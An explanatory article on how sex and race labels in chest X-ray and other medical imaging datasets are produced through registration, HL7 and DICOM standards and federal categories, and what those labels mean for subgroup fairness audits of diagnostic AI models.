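# How sex and race are recorded in medical imaging datasets, and what the labels mean when AI models are audited

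## Sex, gender, race and ancestry, and how an audit uses them

Medical imaging datasets are large collections of X-rays and other scans that hospitals release for research. Each image usually comes with information about the patient, often including sex and sometimes race. Researchers who develop artificial intelligence (AI) models to read scans use the sex and race fields to check whether a model makes more mistakes with some groups of patients than with others. How much they can learn from this check depends on what the fields mean, which can take some work to find out.

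In MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset of chest radiographs (X-rays) from a Boston hospital, one patient's row contains "F" and "WHITE". A researcher runs a model on thousands of these images to detect fluid around the lungs, groups the results by these labels, and calculates the share of patients with fluid that the model missed in each group. If it missed 20% of these patients in the rows with "WHITE" and 30% in the rows with "BLACK", she reports a gap of ten percentage points.

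*MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) lists images, radiology reports and tables of identifiers, but no table of sex or race. To get those, a researcher has to match patient numbers with MIMIC-IV, a companion database from the same hospital's electronic health record (EHR). MIMIC-IV stores sex as a single letter, such as "F", in a column named "gender", which is in a table for information that stays constant through a patient's life. The MIMIC documentation defines the column as "the genotypical sex of the patient", which would mean sex according to the genes. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes patients' sex from the same database but calls it "self-reported".

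All three descriptions lead to the same letter for most patients, but they are different measurements. Hospitals can get a self-report by asking the patient, whereas a genotype requires a laboratory test that they do not routinely run before a chest X-ray.

### Sex and gender

Sex is a set of bodily traits that usually occur together. *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists five: chromosomes, gonads (ovaries or testes), hormones, external genitalia, and secondary characteristics such as breasts. Some biologists start from a single trait instead. *Transcending the Male–Female Binary in Biomedical Research* gives the most basic definition as the size of the reproductive cells, with males producing the smaller kind and females the larger. The other traits often, but not always, follow.

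Hospitals seldom check most of these traits. Sex assigned at birth, the sex recorded for a newborn, is usually based on the external genitals, which are a good guide to the other four traits for most people. *Regional sex differences in human cortical anatomy vary in their morphometric bases*, a study of brain scans, puts the share of people in whom self-reported sex, chromosomes and gonads disagree at under 1%. Dalke and Becker (2022), in *Developing Measures of Intersex Status/Differences in Sex Development at the Population Level*, give 1.7% as the highest estimate for variations in any sex characteristic, and 0.02% to 0.05% for ambiguous genitals. If the 65,379 patients in MIMIC-CXR resemble the general population, the high estimate comes to about 1,100 people, of whom perhaps 13 to 33 had a variation visible at birth. Most of the others will be recorded as M or F, with nothing in the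 label to indicate a variation.

Ahmed, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Twenty years of sex and gender science in health research*, define gender as the roles, behaviors, identities, expressions and institutions that shape how people experience society. Gender identity, one part of this, is the gender a person says they are. Administrative sex is the M, F or other code that a hospital keeps for registration and billing, wherever the code came from. A transgender man can have XX chromosomes, the testosterone level of a typical man and a male gender identity, and his administrative sex may be M or F, depending on whether he or the hospital ever changed it. The National Academies also point out that some sex traits can change over a lifetime, so sex fits poorly in a column meant for things that never change.

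Even with perfect records, sex and gender would be hard to separate. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of heart disease, where women's risk depends on menopause and complications of pregnancy, but also on stress from running a household. An enlarged heart looks the same on a radiograph whether the cause is related to sex or to gender.

### Race, ethnicity and ancestry

Self-reported race is the race a person chooses for themselves from a list of options. Observer-assigned race is the race someone else, such as a registration clerk, records for them. Ethnicity refers more loosely to shared culture, language or origin, and in US hospital records it mostly means whether the patient is Hispanic or Latino. Genetic ancestry is a person's descent from earlier populations, estimated from DNA.

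Ancestry, self-reported race and the race others assign can all differ for one person. A DNA test of a woman with one grandparent from Ghana and three from Scotland would put roughly a quarter of her ancestry in West Africa. She may tick "Black" on a form, and a clerk who glances at her may enter "White". None of these is a measurement error in the usual sense, because each measures something different. According to *Sex and Gender Multidimensionality in Epidemiologic Research*, scholars of health disparities have long recommended distinguishing between such measures, including "street race", their term for the race that others take a person to be. Practice has not yet caught up with this recommendation.

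Radiograph datasets rarely let an audit separate sex from gender or race from ancestry. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), which uses Stanford data, has one of the fuller sets of patient data: age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance type, body mass index, whether the patient has died and whether they need an interpreter. It does at least record race and ethnicity in separate fields. Fan and colleagues, working with the Boston data, report one combined list in which "Hispanic/Latino" is an alternative to "White" and "Black/African American". A patient who is both Hispanic and White could therefore count as White in a comparison by race at Stanford but not in Boston.

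Many scholars call race a social construct, meaning that people drew up the list of races, set the boundaries between them, and could have done both differently. This is compatible with people looking different and with ancestry being real, and the category can still do harm. Social constructs can also affect the body. A national border is a social construct, for example, but adults who grew up on one side of it may have a scar from a tuberculosis vaccine that wasn't offered on the other.

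Race can affect the body in similar ways. In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) note that because access to care is unequal, some racial, ethnic and income groups often see a doctor later, and their disease is more advanced when they are scanned. The images then show a real difference between two groups' lungs that was caused by unequal access to care. Taking that difference for a natural property of the groups would be what philosophers call reification, which means treating a category made by people as if it were a thing found in nature.

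### The main datasets

Research in this field often uses five collections. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes the first four in the table as the basis of most recent AI research on chest radiographs. The fifth, the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), pools scans of the chest and other parts of the body from many institutions.

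| Dataset | Place | Size | Sex supplied? | Race supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 377,110 images, 65,379 patients | Through MIMIC-IV | Through MIMIC-IV, with gaps |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients (slightly fewer in CheXpert Plus) | Yes | Yes, with gaps |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | Yes, as "Patient Gender" | No |
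| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 160,868 images, 67,625 patients | Yes | No |
| MIDRC | Many institutions; host is the University of Chicago | More than 500,000 imaging studies | For part of the collection | For part of the collection |

Column names for sex and gender vary between datasets. The NIH Clinical Center's *NIH Chest X-ray Dataset of 14 Common Thorax Disease Categories* has a "Patient Gender" column, while *PadChest* (2019) has a "PatientSex" field with the options M, F and O for "other". That field comes from DICOM, the international standard for storing medical images with data about the patient and scan. *Data for AI*, a page of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), gives the size of MIDRC in studies, each of which can contain several images. RSNA's *MIDRC Chest Radiographs for COVID (Lin 2024 subset)* (2025) describes a selection that includes only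 studies with age, sex and race on file.

Far fewer datasets record race than sex. Of the 23 public collections available in February 2021 that Yi, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Demographic Reporting in Publicly Available Chest Radiograph Data Sets*, 18 reported sex and two reported race or ethnicity. Where a race field exists, it is incomplete. Fan and colleagues found sex for 94.6% of the patients in their portion of MIMIC-CXR but race for only 79.0%. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that race is "unknown" for 28.2% of patients in CheXpert, and its experiment kept only the patients labelled "black", "white" or "asian". Such exclusions are common, and they limit comparisons by race to patients whose race was recorded. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) also left out every image with a missing value for sex,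 age or, where the dataset included it, race.

Simple counts can also mislead. Fan and colleagues report that their MIMIC-CXR patients are 52.3% women and 47.7% men, while *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* gives nearly the reverse for the same dataset, 47.83% female and 52.17% male. The reversal might come from counting images instead of people, since some patients have many more X-rays than others. The difference is small, but an auditor needs to know whether a figure counts patients or images.

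### How a subgroup audit works

A subgroup audit measures a model's errors separately for each demographic group. The model gives each image a score, for example between 0 and 1, and a score above a chosen decision threshold counts as a positive finding. The table below shows invented results for the model from the opening example, with 100 patients in each row and a threshold of 0.7.

| Label and true condition | Above 0.7 (positive) | 0.3 to 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
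|---|---|---|---|
| "White", fluid | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| "White", no fluid | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| "Black", fluid | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| "Black", no fluid | 5 | 15 | 80 |

The false negative rate is the share of patients with the finding whom the model misses. It is 20% for the first group (15 plus 5 out of 100) and 30% for the second. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the finding whom the model flags. It is 10% for the first group and 5% for the second. So among patients with the label "Black", the model misses a larger share of those with the finding and wrongly flags a smaller share of those without it.

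The third measure, AUROC, ignores the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only three score bands, a tie counts as half a win. For the "White" rows, a sick patient in the top band beats the 90 healthy patients in the lower bands and ties with 10, a success rate of 0.95. The same reasoning gives 0.80 for the middle band and 0.35 for the bottom one. Weighted by the number of sick patients in each band, the sum is

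0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.8975.

For the "Black" rows it is

0.70 × 0.975 + 0.20 × 0.875 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.8975.

The two AUROCs are identical, so an auditor who looked only at AUROC would find no gap. Within each group, the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well. But it gives lower scores to the whole second group, sick and healthy alike, so a single threshold misses more of that group's sick patients. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would cut missed diagnoses to 5% in the first group and 10% in the second, but would cause false alarms for 30% and 20% of healthy patients. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on the disease. In pneumonia, the example Rafferty and Rajan use, a missed diagnosis can delay life-saving treatment, and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

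Some gaps between groups have little to do with the model. With 100 sick patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the ten-point difference runs from about −2 to 22 points, so chance alone could produce it. The choice of measure can also produce a gap. Ferrante and Echeveste discuss the Dice coefficient, a common score for how well a model outlines an organ, which drops more for each missed pixel in a small organ than in a large one. A model that outlines children's and adults' hearts equally well could therefore score lower on children. They also describe the opposite error, in which a model that works poorly for a group can get good results on it because its patients reach the hospital late, when disease is advanced and easier to spot.

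The "true condition" is also a label, which in most of these datasets software extracted from the radiologist's written report. Chambon and colleagues tested such software on CheXpert Plus using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and misses. The version that did best against experts who read the same reports scored 0.93 on that test, but only 0.34 against experts who looked at the images. No version scored above 0.44 against the image readings. An audit therefore relies on uncertain labels for both the condition and the groups it compares.

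### Protected attributes

The choice of groups comes more from law than from medicine. Fairness researchers call sex and race "protected attributes", a term based on the characteristics that discrimination law protects from unequal treatment. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also barred discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added a ban on sex discrimination in health care. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine "protected characteristics", including age and disability.

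Comparing outcomes by group also has legal origins. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer's test could be unlawful, even if every applicant took the same one, when it excluded Black applicants at a higher rate and had no proven connection to the job. Auditors apply the same reasoning when they compare a model's results across subgroups.

Discrimination law does not need a biological definition of race. A landlord who turns a man away because he thinks the man is Black has discriminated by race, whatever the man's DNA might show, and British law covers the case even if the landlord guessed wrong. Ferrante and Echeveste stress that which groups count as protected depends on the region and changes over time. This probably helps explain why every dataset in the table with a race field is American.

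Unlike the landlord, a model that reads radiographs never meets the patient. It receives only an image, so whatever makes it err more often for one group has to reach it through that image, for example through body shape, the stage of the disease, the machine, or the way a technician positioned the patient. The label in the database may track any of these closely, loosely or hardly at all. A reported gap between "Black" and "White", or between "M" and "F", might therefore be a gap between people who describe themselves differently, between people whom a clerk sorted differently, or between people who came to the hospital early and people who came late.

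## How the sex field gets its value

The letter in a dataset's sex column usually starts at a hospital's registration desk and passes through several computer systems before a researcher downloads it. Most of these steps follow standards published by two organizations, Health Level Seven (HL7) for messages between hospital systems and the DICOM committee for image formats. Both explain their standards with the same invented patient, a man whose recorded sex no longer matches how he describes himself.

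### From the registration desk to the dataset

HL7's *DICOM use case* follows a patient's hospital visit from the waiting room to the final report, and DICOM (2026) gives his details. He was born on March 28, 1978. His hospital record has the name Janet Smith and lists his administrative sex as F because earlier admissions did. In July 2022 he arrives for a heart scan by positron emission tomography (PET), which measures how tissue takes up a radioactive tracer, and tells the staff that he identifies as male and is taking hormones. In HL7's account, he introduces himself as John, and the clerk finds him by his date of birth, checks him in and starts a change of name. By the end of the visit, his name in the system is John Smith, but his sex is still recorded as F.

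When a doctor orders a scan in the electronic health record, the patient's recorded sex can reach the radiology department with the order, before the patient arrives. The record system sends the order as an HL7 message, a few lines of text that each begin with a three-letter code. The PID line identifies the patient, and its eighth field, PID-8, holds the letter for sex. An early version of the format called this field "Sex" and offered the codes F, M, O and U without defining them, according to HL7's *Standards History*. A later version renamed it "Administrative Sex". The current list, HL7's *administrativeSex*, has seven codes: female, male, other, unknown, ambiguous, not applicable and non-binary (X), which is the only one with a definition longer than its name.

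Next, the radiology scheduling system turns the order into an entry on the worklist, the list of upcoming examinations that a scanner downloads. The value in PID-8 goes into a DICOM field called Patient's Sex. Software finds this field by its tag, (0010,0040), which one HL7 page misprints as (0010,0008). When the technologist picks Janet Smith from the list, the scanner loads her details and copies them into each image's header, a block of data stored with the picture.

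DICOM's *Patient Demographic Module* (2025) defines the field as "Sex of the named Patient" and allows M, F or O for "other". Four of HL7's seven codes have no counterpart in DICOM, so somebody has to decide what the software does with them. An X in the hospital record probably becomes an O or a blank.

DICOM has a separate list of codes for sex when it is used clinically, for example to choose a child's growth chart. In DICOM's *CID 7455 Sex* (2024), an administrative O translates by default to "undetermined", so someone who chose a non-binary marker at registration could appear in a measurement report as a person whose sex doctors had failed to determine. DICOM's *CID 7455 Sex* (2026) no longer has that translation, but it still notes that the clinical value often defaults to the administrative one.

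The letter for sex finally reaches the dataset's spreadsheet either with the images or from the hospital record. PadChest's letters probably came with the images, since the column has the DICOM name. MIMIC-CXR's letters come from the hospital record and never went through the scanner. The route matters because staff can change what the scanner stores without changing the hospital record.

### Why staff change the letter

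HL7's *External Standards* traces DICOM's description of the patient to 1985 or earlier and reports that it had not changed since 1995. The description had one mandatory field for sex and, at first, no instructions for using it. Hospitals came to use that field for administrative sex, for gender identity and for what HL7 now calls the sex parameter for clinical use, a code that indicates which sex-linked reference values fit a patient for a particular purpose.

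Some scanners use the letter in calculations. HL7 mentions the standardized uptake value (SUV), which compares the amount of tracer in a piece of tissue with the amount that would be there if the whole dose had spread evenly through the body. The simplest version divides the dose by body weight and has no need for sex. But fat takes up little of the usual tracer, so many departments replace weight with lean mass, which software estimates from height, weight and sex. One common pair of formulas, with weight in kilograms and BMI as body mass index, is

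M: lean mass = 9270 × weight ÷ (6680 + 216 × BMI)

F: lean mass = 9270 × weight ÷ (8780 + 244 × BMI).

For a person who weighs 70 kg and is 1.70 m tall (BMI 24.2), the formulas give a lean mass of 54.5 kg with an M and 44.2 kg with an F. The uptake value is proportional to lean mass, so it is 23% higher for the same tissue with an M. If a clerk corrected the letter from F to M between two scans, a doctor comparing them might think a tumor had become more active.

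Radiation dose reports also depend on the letter in the sex field, because dose models use different sensitivities for men and women. HL7 points out that all these calculations rest on statistics from large groups of patients. The statistics describe a typical man or a typical woman, and a man who has taken testosterone for two years may not resemble either.

The kidney function calculation causes trouble in John Smith's case. Before injecting contrast dye, which can harm weak kidneys, the technologist checks his blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. Laboratories use creatinine to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter, and the formula differs by sex. For a 44-year-old with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the formula most US laboratories now use gives about 57 if the patient's sex is recorded as F and 76 if it is recorded as M. Doctors usually regard anything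 below 60 as reduced, so his result suggests a possible kidney problem only if he is recorded as F.

A technologist who knows that an F in the sex field will produce a wrong number can enter an M instead. HL7 reports that operators occasionally do this, and that the M then conflicts with other systems that use the field for registration or identity. HL7 gives no figure for how often.

Staff probably override the sex field less often for chest radiographs. Taking a chest X-ray doesn't require a lean mass or creatinine value, and the recorded sex doesn't affect the image, so they have less reason to change it. PET datasets are more exposed to this problem than the collections used in most audits.

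### The newer DICOM fields

DICOM's answer was to give each job its own field. The change has the name Supplement 233, and the Australian Digital Health Agency's *Supplement 233* describes its purpose as fixing an oversimplified single male/female code. Jörg Riesmeier, answering a technical question from Liu (2025), in *UR VR and VM Inconsistency in DICOM Standards*, dates its arrival in the standard to April 2025. DICOM's *Patient Study Module* (2026) has four new fields, all optional:

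| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Gender identity | The patient's own sense of being a man, a woman, non-binary or something else, which staff find out by asking |
| Sex parameters for clinical use | Which sex-linked settings or reference ranges suit the patient, judging by organs, hormone tests, genetic tests and similar evidence |
| Names to use | What staff should call the patient, whatever the legal name |
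| Pronouns | How staff should refer to the patient in notes and instructions |

Each entry can have a start and an end date, so the record can hold a history. In one of DICOM's examples, a man loses his testicles to cancer. His parameters are "Male-typical" from birth until the operation and neither male-typical nor female-typical afterwards. His gender identity has not changed, and presumably the M on his insurance card hasn't either. The names field can also record preferences that have little to do with gender. DICOM's *Sex and Gender Examples* (2026) includes an imagined patient, "Herr Professor Doktor Schmidt", who is particular about his titles.

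John Smith's order uses most of the new fields, but PID-8 still has an F. The order lists his gender identity as male from July 15, 2022. It lists his clinical parameters as male-typical from the same day, with a comment that hormone treatment calls for male creatinine ranges. A second entry lists female-typical parameters from his birth until that day.

More fields give systems more chances to use different values for the same patient. HL7 describes an example in a draft written before the fields were final. The radiologist notices that a female parameter in the record contradicts the comment about male ranges, and calls the doctor who ordered the scan. The image archive later detects two clinical parameters with different values and prompts the radiologist to type M or F before it will calculate an uptake value. An AI program that also receives the images uses the entry that starts on the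 patient's date of birth, which is "female-typical", and so applies female reference values, even though staff at the same visit judge his kidneys by male ranges.

Both choices may be reasonable. HL7 says that algorithms in fields such as cardiology and neurology need sex at birth. An auditor checking whether the AI program worked equally well for men and women would still have to decide which group John Smith belongs to. The old F, the new gender identity and the two clinical parameters do not all put him in the same group.

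The old Patient's Sex field remains because HL7 and DICOM wanted existing archives to stay valid without modification and old scanners to keep working. They planned to explain in the field's description that the value reflects the administrative choices of whoever created the record, and that clinical software should prefer the new parameters where they exist.

HL7 had also expected DICOM to add a field called Recorded Sex and Gender, but it is not among the four fields that DICOM lists. In HL7's model, this record stores a value with the date someone obtained it, the organization that issued it, and the name and description of the field it came from. An auditor would want much the same information about every label.

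The new fields come too late for the datasets that auditors use today. The images in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14 and PadChest all date from 2017 or earlier, and no one can later fill in a patient's gender identity from an anonymous file. New images may also lack the fields, because the fields are optional and a scanner can only copy what the hospital sends. Ringholm, a Dutch source on health data standards, reports that the national guides for HL7 messages in the Netherlands do not yet cover the clinical parameter, although they have a way to send the gender a patient reports.

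### What the data dictionaries call it

Because most labels come from a single old field, researchers have to rely on the data dictionary, the document that explains each column of a dataset. Data dictionaries are often short. The MIMIC-IV dictionary has a single sentence on the "gender" column, the one about "genotypical sex", and it doesn't mention a genetic test.

MIMIC's table of 425,087 emergency department visits also has a "gender" column, but *The edstays table* defines it as the patient's "administrative gender as documented in the hospital system". Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, found that the dataset's creators also used the phrase "administrative gender" in their article introducing MIMIC-IV, for the same column that the dictionary calls genotypical. She considers it implausible that the hospital tested every patient's genes. The administrative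 definition is much more likely to be right, and "genotypical" was perhaps an attempt to say that the column means sex and not gender.

Researchers who use the data have added a third description, "self-reported." Fan and colleagues used it for the value, and so does *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025), which analyzes public records of emergency visits to one US medical center between 2011 and 2019. The place and dates fit the MIMIC emergency table. If the paper used that table, the table's dictionary supports "self-reported" for race but not for gender.

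The technical specifications in a data dictionary can be more informative than the definitions. MIMIC does not allow the gender column in its patient table to be empty, and Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* counts a value for all 364,627 patients, 191,984 of them female. Yet Fan and colleagues had no sex for about one in twenty of their MIMIC-CXR patients. The value is probably missing because these patients have X-rays but no row in the companion database, not because the hospital didn't know their sex. An auditor who drops them excludes patients who may differ from the rest in how often they came to the hospital or how ill they were.

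A column that can never be empty also hides doubt, because a clerk who is unsure has to enter something. By contrast, the "gender" column in eICU, a database of intensive care stays at many US hospitals, can be left empty or hold Male, Female, Unknown or Other. eICU's data dictionary, the *patient* page, marks the column as stored, meaning that the database's creators kept the value as they found it, whereas they transformed age to protect the oldest patients. The page does not explain where the hospitals got the value, or how "Unknown" differs from an empty cell.

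Among the chest radiograph datasets, NIH ChestX-ray14 has a column called "Patient Gender" and CheXpert has one called "Sex". Both columns, like the one in PadChest, probably hold a letter taken from administrative records, and whoever built each spreadsheet probably just chose the heading. The different names are not good evidence that the NIH asked patients about their gender or that Stanford determined sex by physical examination.

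### Federal columns renamed in 2025

The White House's Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism And Restoring Biological Truth* (2025), defines sex as a fixed biological classification based on the type of reproductive cell. It also requires US federal agencies to write "sex" instead of "gender" in their documents, so a field's heading can easily change while its data stay the same.

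Agencies applied the order to data they had already collected. ResDAC, a center at the University of Minnesota that helps researchers use Medicare and Medicaid data, notes that one field in a heart disease registry was renamed "sex" in 2025 because of the order. The note doesn't mention asking patients a new question or checking their old answers.

Many agencies left no such note. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) describes a Department of Veterans Affairs dataset on health care use in 2021. The dataset had not changed since its publication in 2022, but on March 5, 2025 the department renamed its "gender" column "sex" and made the same switch in the title and description. The dataset's change log was still empty on May 1.

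The researchers found this by comparing federal health datasets with older copies in the Internet Archive. Euronews (2025) reports that they looked at 232 datasets edited between late January and late March 2025, leaving out those that agencies update regularly. About half had substantial alterations. Agencies had replaced "gender" with "sex" in 106 datasets, and acknowledged a change in only 15. The sample covers only datasets with an archived copy, so these proportions may not hold for federal data in general. The comparison also covered only words, so it would have missed any change to numerical values (The Journalist's Resource, *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*, 2025).

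Some of the edits may have been improvements. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording made the description more consistent, because the old wording had used "gender" for data also labeled "sex". Whether "sex" is the better name for a column depends on how the data were collected. Freilich objects that a researcher who trusts a heading will get a wrong answer if the data measure something else. This was already a risk with "gender", but an undocumented change makes the mismatch harder to notice.

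By 2026 the government was removing data as well as renaming it. KFF's *Disappearing Federal Data* had already found, in a review as of August 2025, that agencies were mostly deleting variables on race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender identity. In September 2026 the Associated Press' *Trump administration scrubs data on gender-based bullying from school civil rights survey* (2026) reported that a new release of a major school survey no longer included any data on nonbinary students. Zapler's *Trump escalates war on federal data* (2026) describes an administration reshaping or ending data collection, and dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* had 375 entries on October 5, 2026. Losing a separate gender identity column makes a sex column harder to interpret than a new heading does, because comparing the two columns is one of the few ways to find out what the sex column holds.

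The order does not directly cover most radiograph datasets, because they come from private hospitals or from Spain. The exception is NIH ChestX-ray14, which comes from a federal hospital. Anyone who audits a model on it should record the date they downloaded the file, in case later copies have a different heading.

### What the clerk did

Standards and dictionaries define what a field is meant to hold, but they are nearly useless for finding out what staff actually entered. Barlas writes that the Boston hospital could have obtained the letter from a state identity document, a form the patient filled in, or an intake worker's impression of the patient. She is also unsure how the hospital recorded intersex and transgender patients.

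The practice may well have varied within one hospital. A patient with an appointment can answer questions at a desk. Ambulances brought in the patients for 155,752 of the emergency visits in the MIMIC table, more than a third of the total, and some of those patients could not speak. The clerk may not ask a returning patient at all. John Smith's F, for example, came from earlier admissions. An F or M in a 2022 record can therefore be one that someone chose decades earlier.

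Patients have practical reasons to change their recorded sex or leave it as it is. HL7 notes that a gender mismatch can delay a prescription at the pharmacy, and the body that sets US pharmacy standards has approved an extra field for sex assigned at birth to prevent such delays. A transgender man might keep an F on his record, even though it doesn't match his gender, so that his insurer will pay for cervical screening without a dispute.

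In Boston, some of this history existed in hospital audit trails, which are logs of who opened a patient's record and what they changed. A researcher with those logs could count how often someone switched an F to an M, and see whether it happened at registration or after a scan. The MIMIC-IV team removed the audit trails before releasing the data. The team also merged some duplicate records for the same person, and if two of those had different letters, the published table shows only one.

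## How the race field gets its value

A clerk enters race at registration, along with the letter for sex, but race rarely goes on to the scanner. It mostly stays in the hospital record, so researchers who want it have to look it up afterwards and match it to the images by patient number. The label in a dataset therefore depends on the hospital's list of categories, how someone filled in the field, and the choices researchers made when they joined the two sources.

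### At the registration desk

Staff can ask patients for their race or judge it by looking at them, and official guidance favors asking. A brochure for hospitals from the Oklahoma State Department of Health rules out recording race by observation, even when a patient's race seems obvious to staff who have seen the patient for years. The Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, also recommended that hospitals ask patients or their caretakers, because it expected a clerk's observation to be less accurate.

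Practice has sometimes been looser. *On the Coding and Reporting of Race and Ethnicity in New Hampshire* (2005) describes a survey of hospitals that report to the state's cancer registry. Many had no policy on collecting race, their computer systems did not support the national guidelines, and staff relied on patients' appearance. The survey is weak evidence about practice in Boston or at Stanford, because New Hampshire is a small, mostly White state. It is recent enough to be relevant, though, because CheXpert's earliest images date from the same decade.

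Some patients refuse to answer, and others are never asked. Oklahoma's brochure puts both under "Unknown". AHRQ, a federal health research agency, hosts guidance for California hospitals. Under that guidance, staff record a refusal as "Declined" in their own system but report it to the state as "Unknown", so anyone who uses the state's data can't tell why the answer is missing.

### The federal categories

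Most US hospitals use categories from Statistical Policy Directive 15, a standard for race and ethnicity in federal data. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in 1977, when the government needed figures to enforce new civil rights laws. *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* set out, in 1997, the version that applied when hospitals took most of the images in today's radiograph datasets.

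The 1997 version has two questions, one on whether the person is Hispanic or Latino and one on race. The race question has five options: White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander. People can choose more than one race, but there is no "multiracial" box. OMB describes the categories as "a social-political construct" without an anthropological or scientific basis. It prefers that people classify themselves, but accepts that for some record systems an observer's judgement is "more practical".

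Many Hispanic people did not find a category that fit them in the race question. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million people, either gave no race or were counted under "Some Other Race" alone (OMB, 2024). The 2024 revision of the directive merges the separate race and ethnicity questions into one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and lets people select all the categories that apply. "Hispanic or Latino" is now one of seven categories, and a person who ticks only that box has given a complete answer. The revision also adds a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people the 1997 version counted as White.

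Four invented patients show what the change does:

| Patient | 1997 form | 2024 form |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with Lebanese parents | Not Hispanic; White | Middle Eastern or North African |
| Mexican American man who identifies with none of the five races | Hispanic; race left blank | Hispanic |
| Dominican woman who considers herself Black | Hispanic; Black | Hispanic and Black, or only Hispanic |
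| Man with a Black mother and a White father | Not Hispanic; Black and White | Black and White |

The uncertain entry for the Dominican woman reflects a dispute about the combined form. Some commenters on the draft feared that Afro-Latinos would tick only "Hispanic" on it and be left out of counts of Black Americans. A 2015 Census Bureau test, which sampled 1.2 million homes, found no significant difference in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos between the two formats. But OMB also reports interviews with Afro-Latino participants who had chosen both categories when they signed up. When shown the combined question, about half chose only "Hispanic or Latino".

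Small changes in wording can also alter the answers. In a later test, a note that people "may report more than one group" unintentionally led considerably fewer people to do so, and OMB left it out. A dataset that mixed answers from the 1997 and 2024 forms would probably show a drop in White patients at the changeover, even if the patients were the same.

### Adoption by late 2026

The 2024 version is still officially in force, but the government has slowed its adoption and may abandon it. In September 2025, OMB (2025) announced that the revisions "continue to be in effect" but postponed two deadlines. Federal agencies now have until September 28, 2029, to change their forms, six months longer than before. OMB (2026) then postponed the other deadline, for submitting plans for the change, by another year, to March 28, 2027. Between the two announcements, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported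 the first public confirmation that officials were considering not using the new categories at all.

Some agencies have already switched to the new question, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The Census Bureau had planned to add it to its largest survey, the American Community Survey, in 2027, but stopped those plans in May 2026. Its rehearsal for the next census, which ended in August, used the 2020 race and ethnicity questions.

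In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed dropping race from the census. The bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) lists race among "immaterial personal characteristics" that should not distort the count. The proposal would bar questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from 2030 onward, according to Grossi's *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (2026). It is not final, since Congress has final authority over the census and a new administration could reverse the plan in 2029.

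Hospitals could still ask about race under the proposal, but their data would be harder to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 520,000 White and 85,000 Black Americans in 2023. But Black Americans die of it at a 21% higher rate, which researchers can calculate only if they know the size of each group. An auditor needs the same population figures to tell whether a dataset has too few patients from some group. The American Community Survey would still ask about race, but it uses the census as its benchmark.

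The labels depend more on the rules for hospital software, which still refer to the 1997 categories. ASTP's *Ethnicity*, a page from the federal office that sets data standards for health records, requires the 1997 directive together with a code set from 2000. Several organizations have asked the office to combine race and ethnicity into one element, and one of them mentions the office's plans to adopt the 2024 version. Until the office adopts it, new hospital data will probably keep the old structure.

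### Race in the image file

A DICOM image file has a field for race, defined as "Ethnic group or race of Patient". For years this field held one text value of up to 16 characters, and a scanner could leave it out.

Many of the federal categories don't fit into 16 characters. DICOM's *Ethnic Group SH VR too short* (2024), a request to correct the standard, reports that longer descriptions are cut off when they arrive from the hospital record, and that the shortened version is then passed to other systems. "Black or African American" becomes "Black or African", which a reader can still work out. "American Indian or Alaska native" becomes "American Indian", which looks like a complete answer but is wrong for an Alaska Native patient.

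DICOM has since retired the field and replaced it with Ethnic Groups, which allows longer entries and can hold several values. A separate field takes codes instead of text. The codes come from DICOM's *CID 6099 Racial Group* (2024), which states that it "does not distinguish race from ethnic group". The list pools categories from different countries, so they overlap. "Asian race", "Indian race" and "Asian or Pacific Islander race" would all fit a patient whose parents came from Mumbai, so two hospitals could reasonably choose different codes for her.

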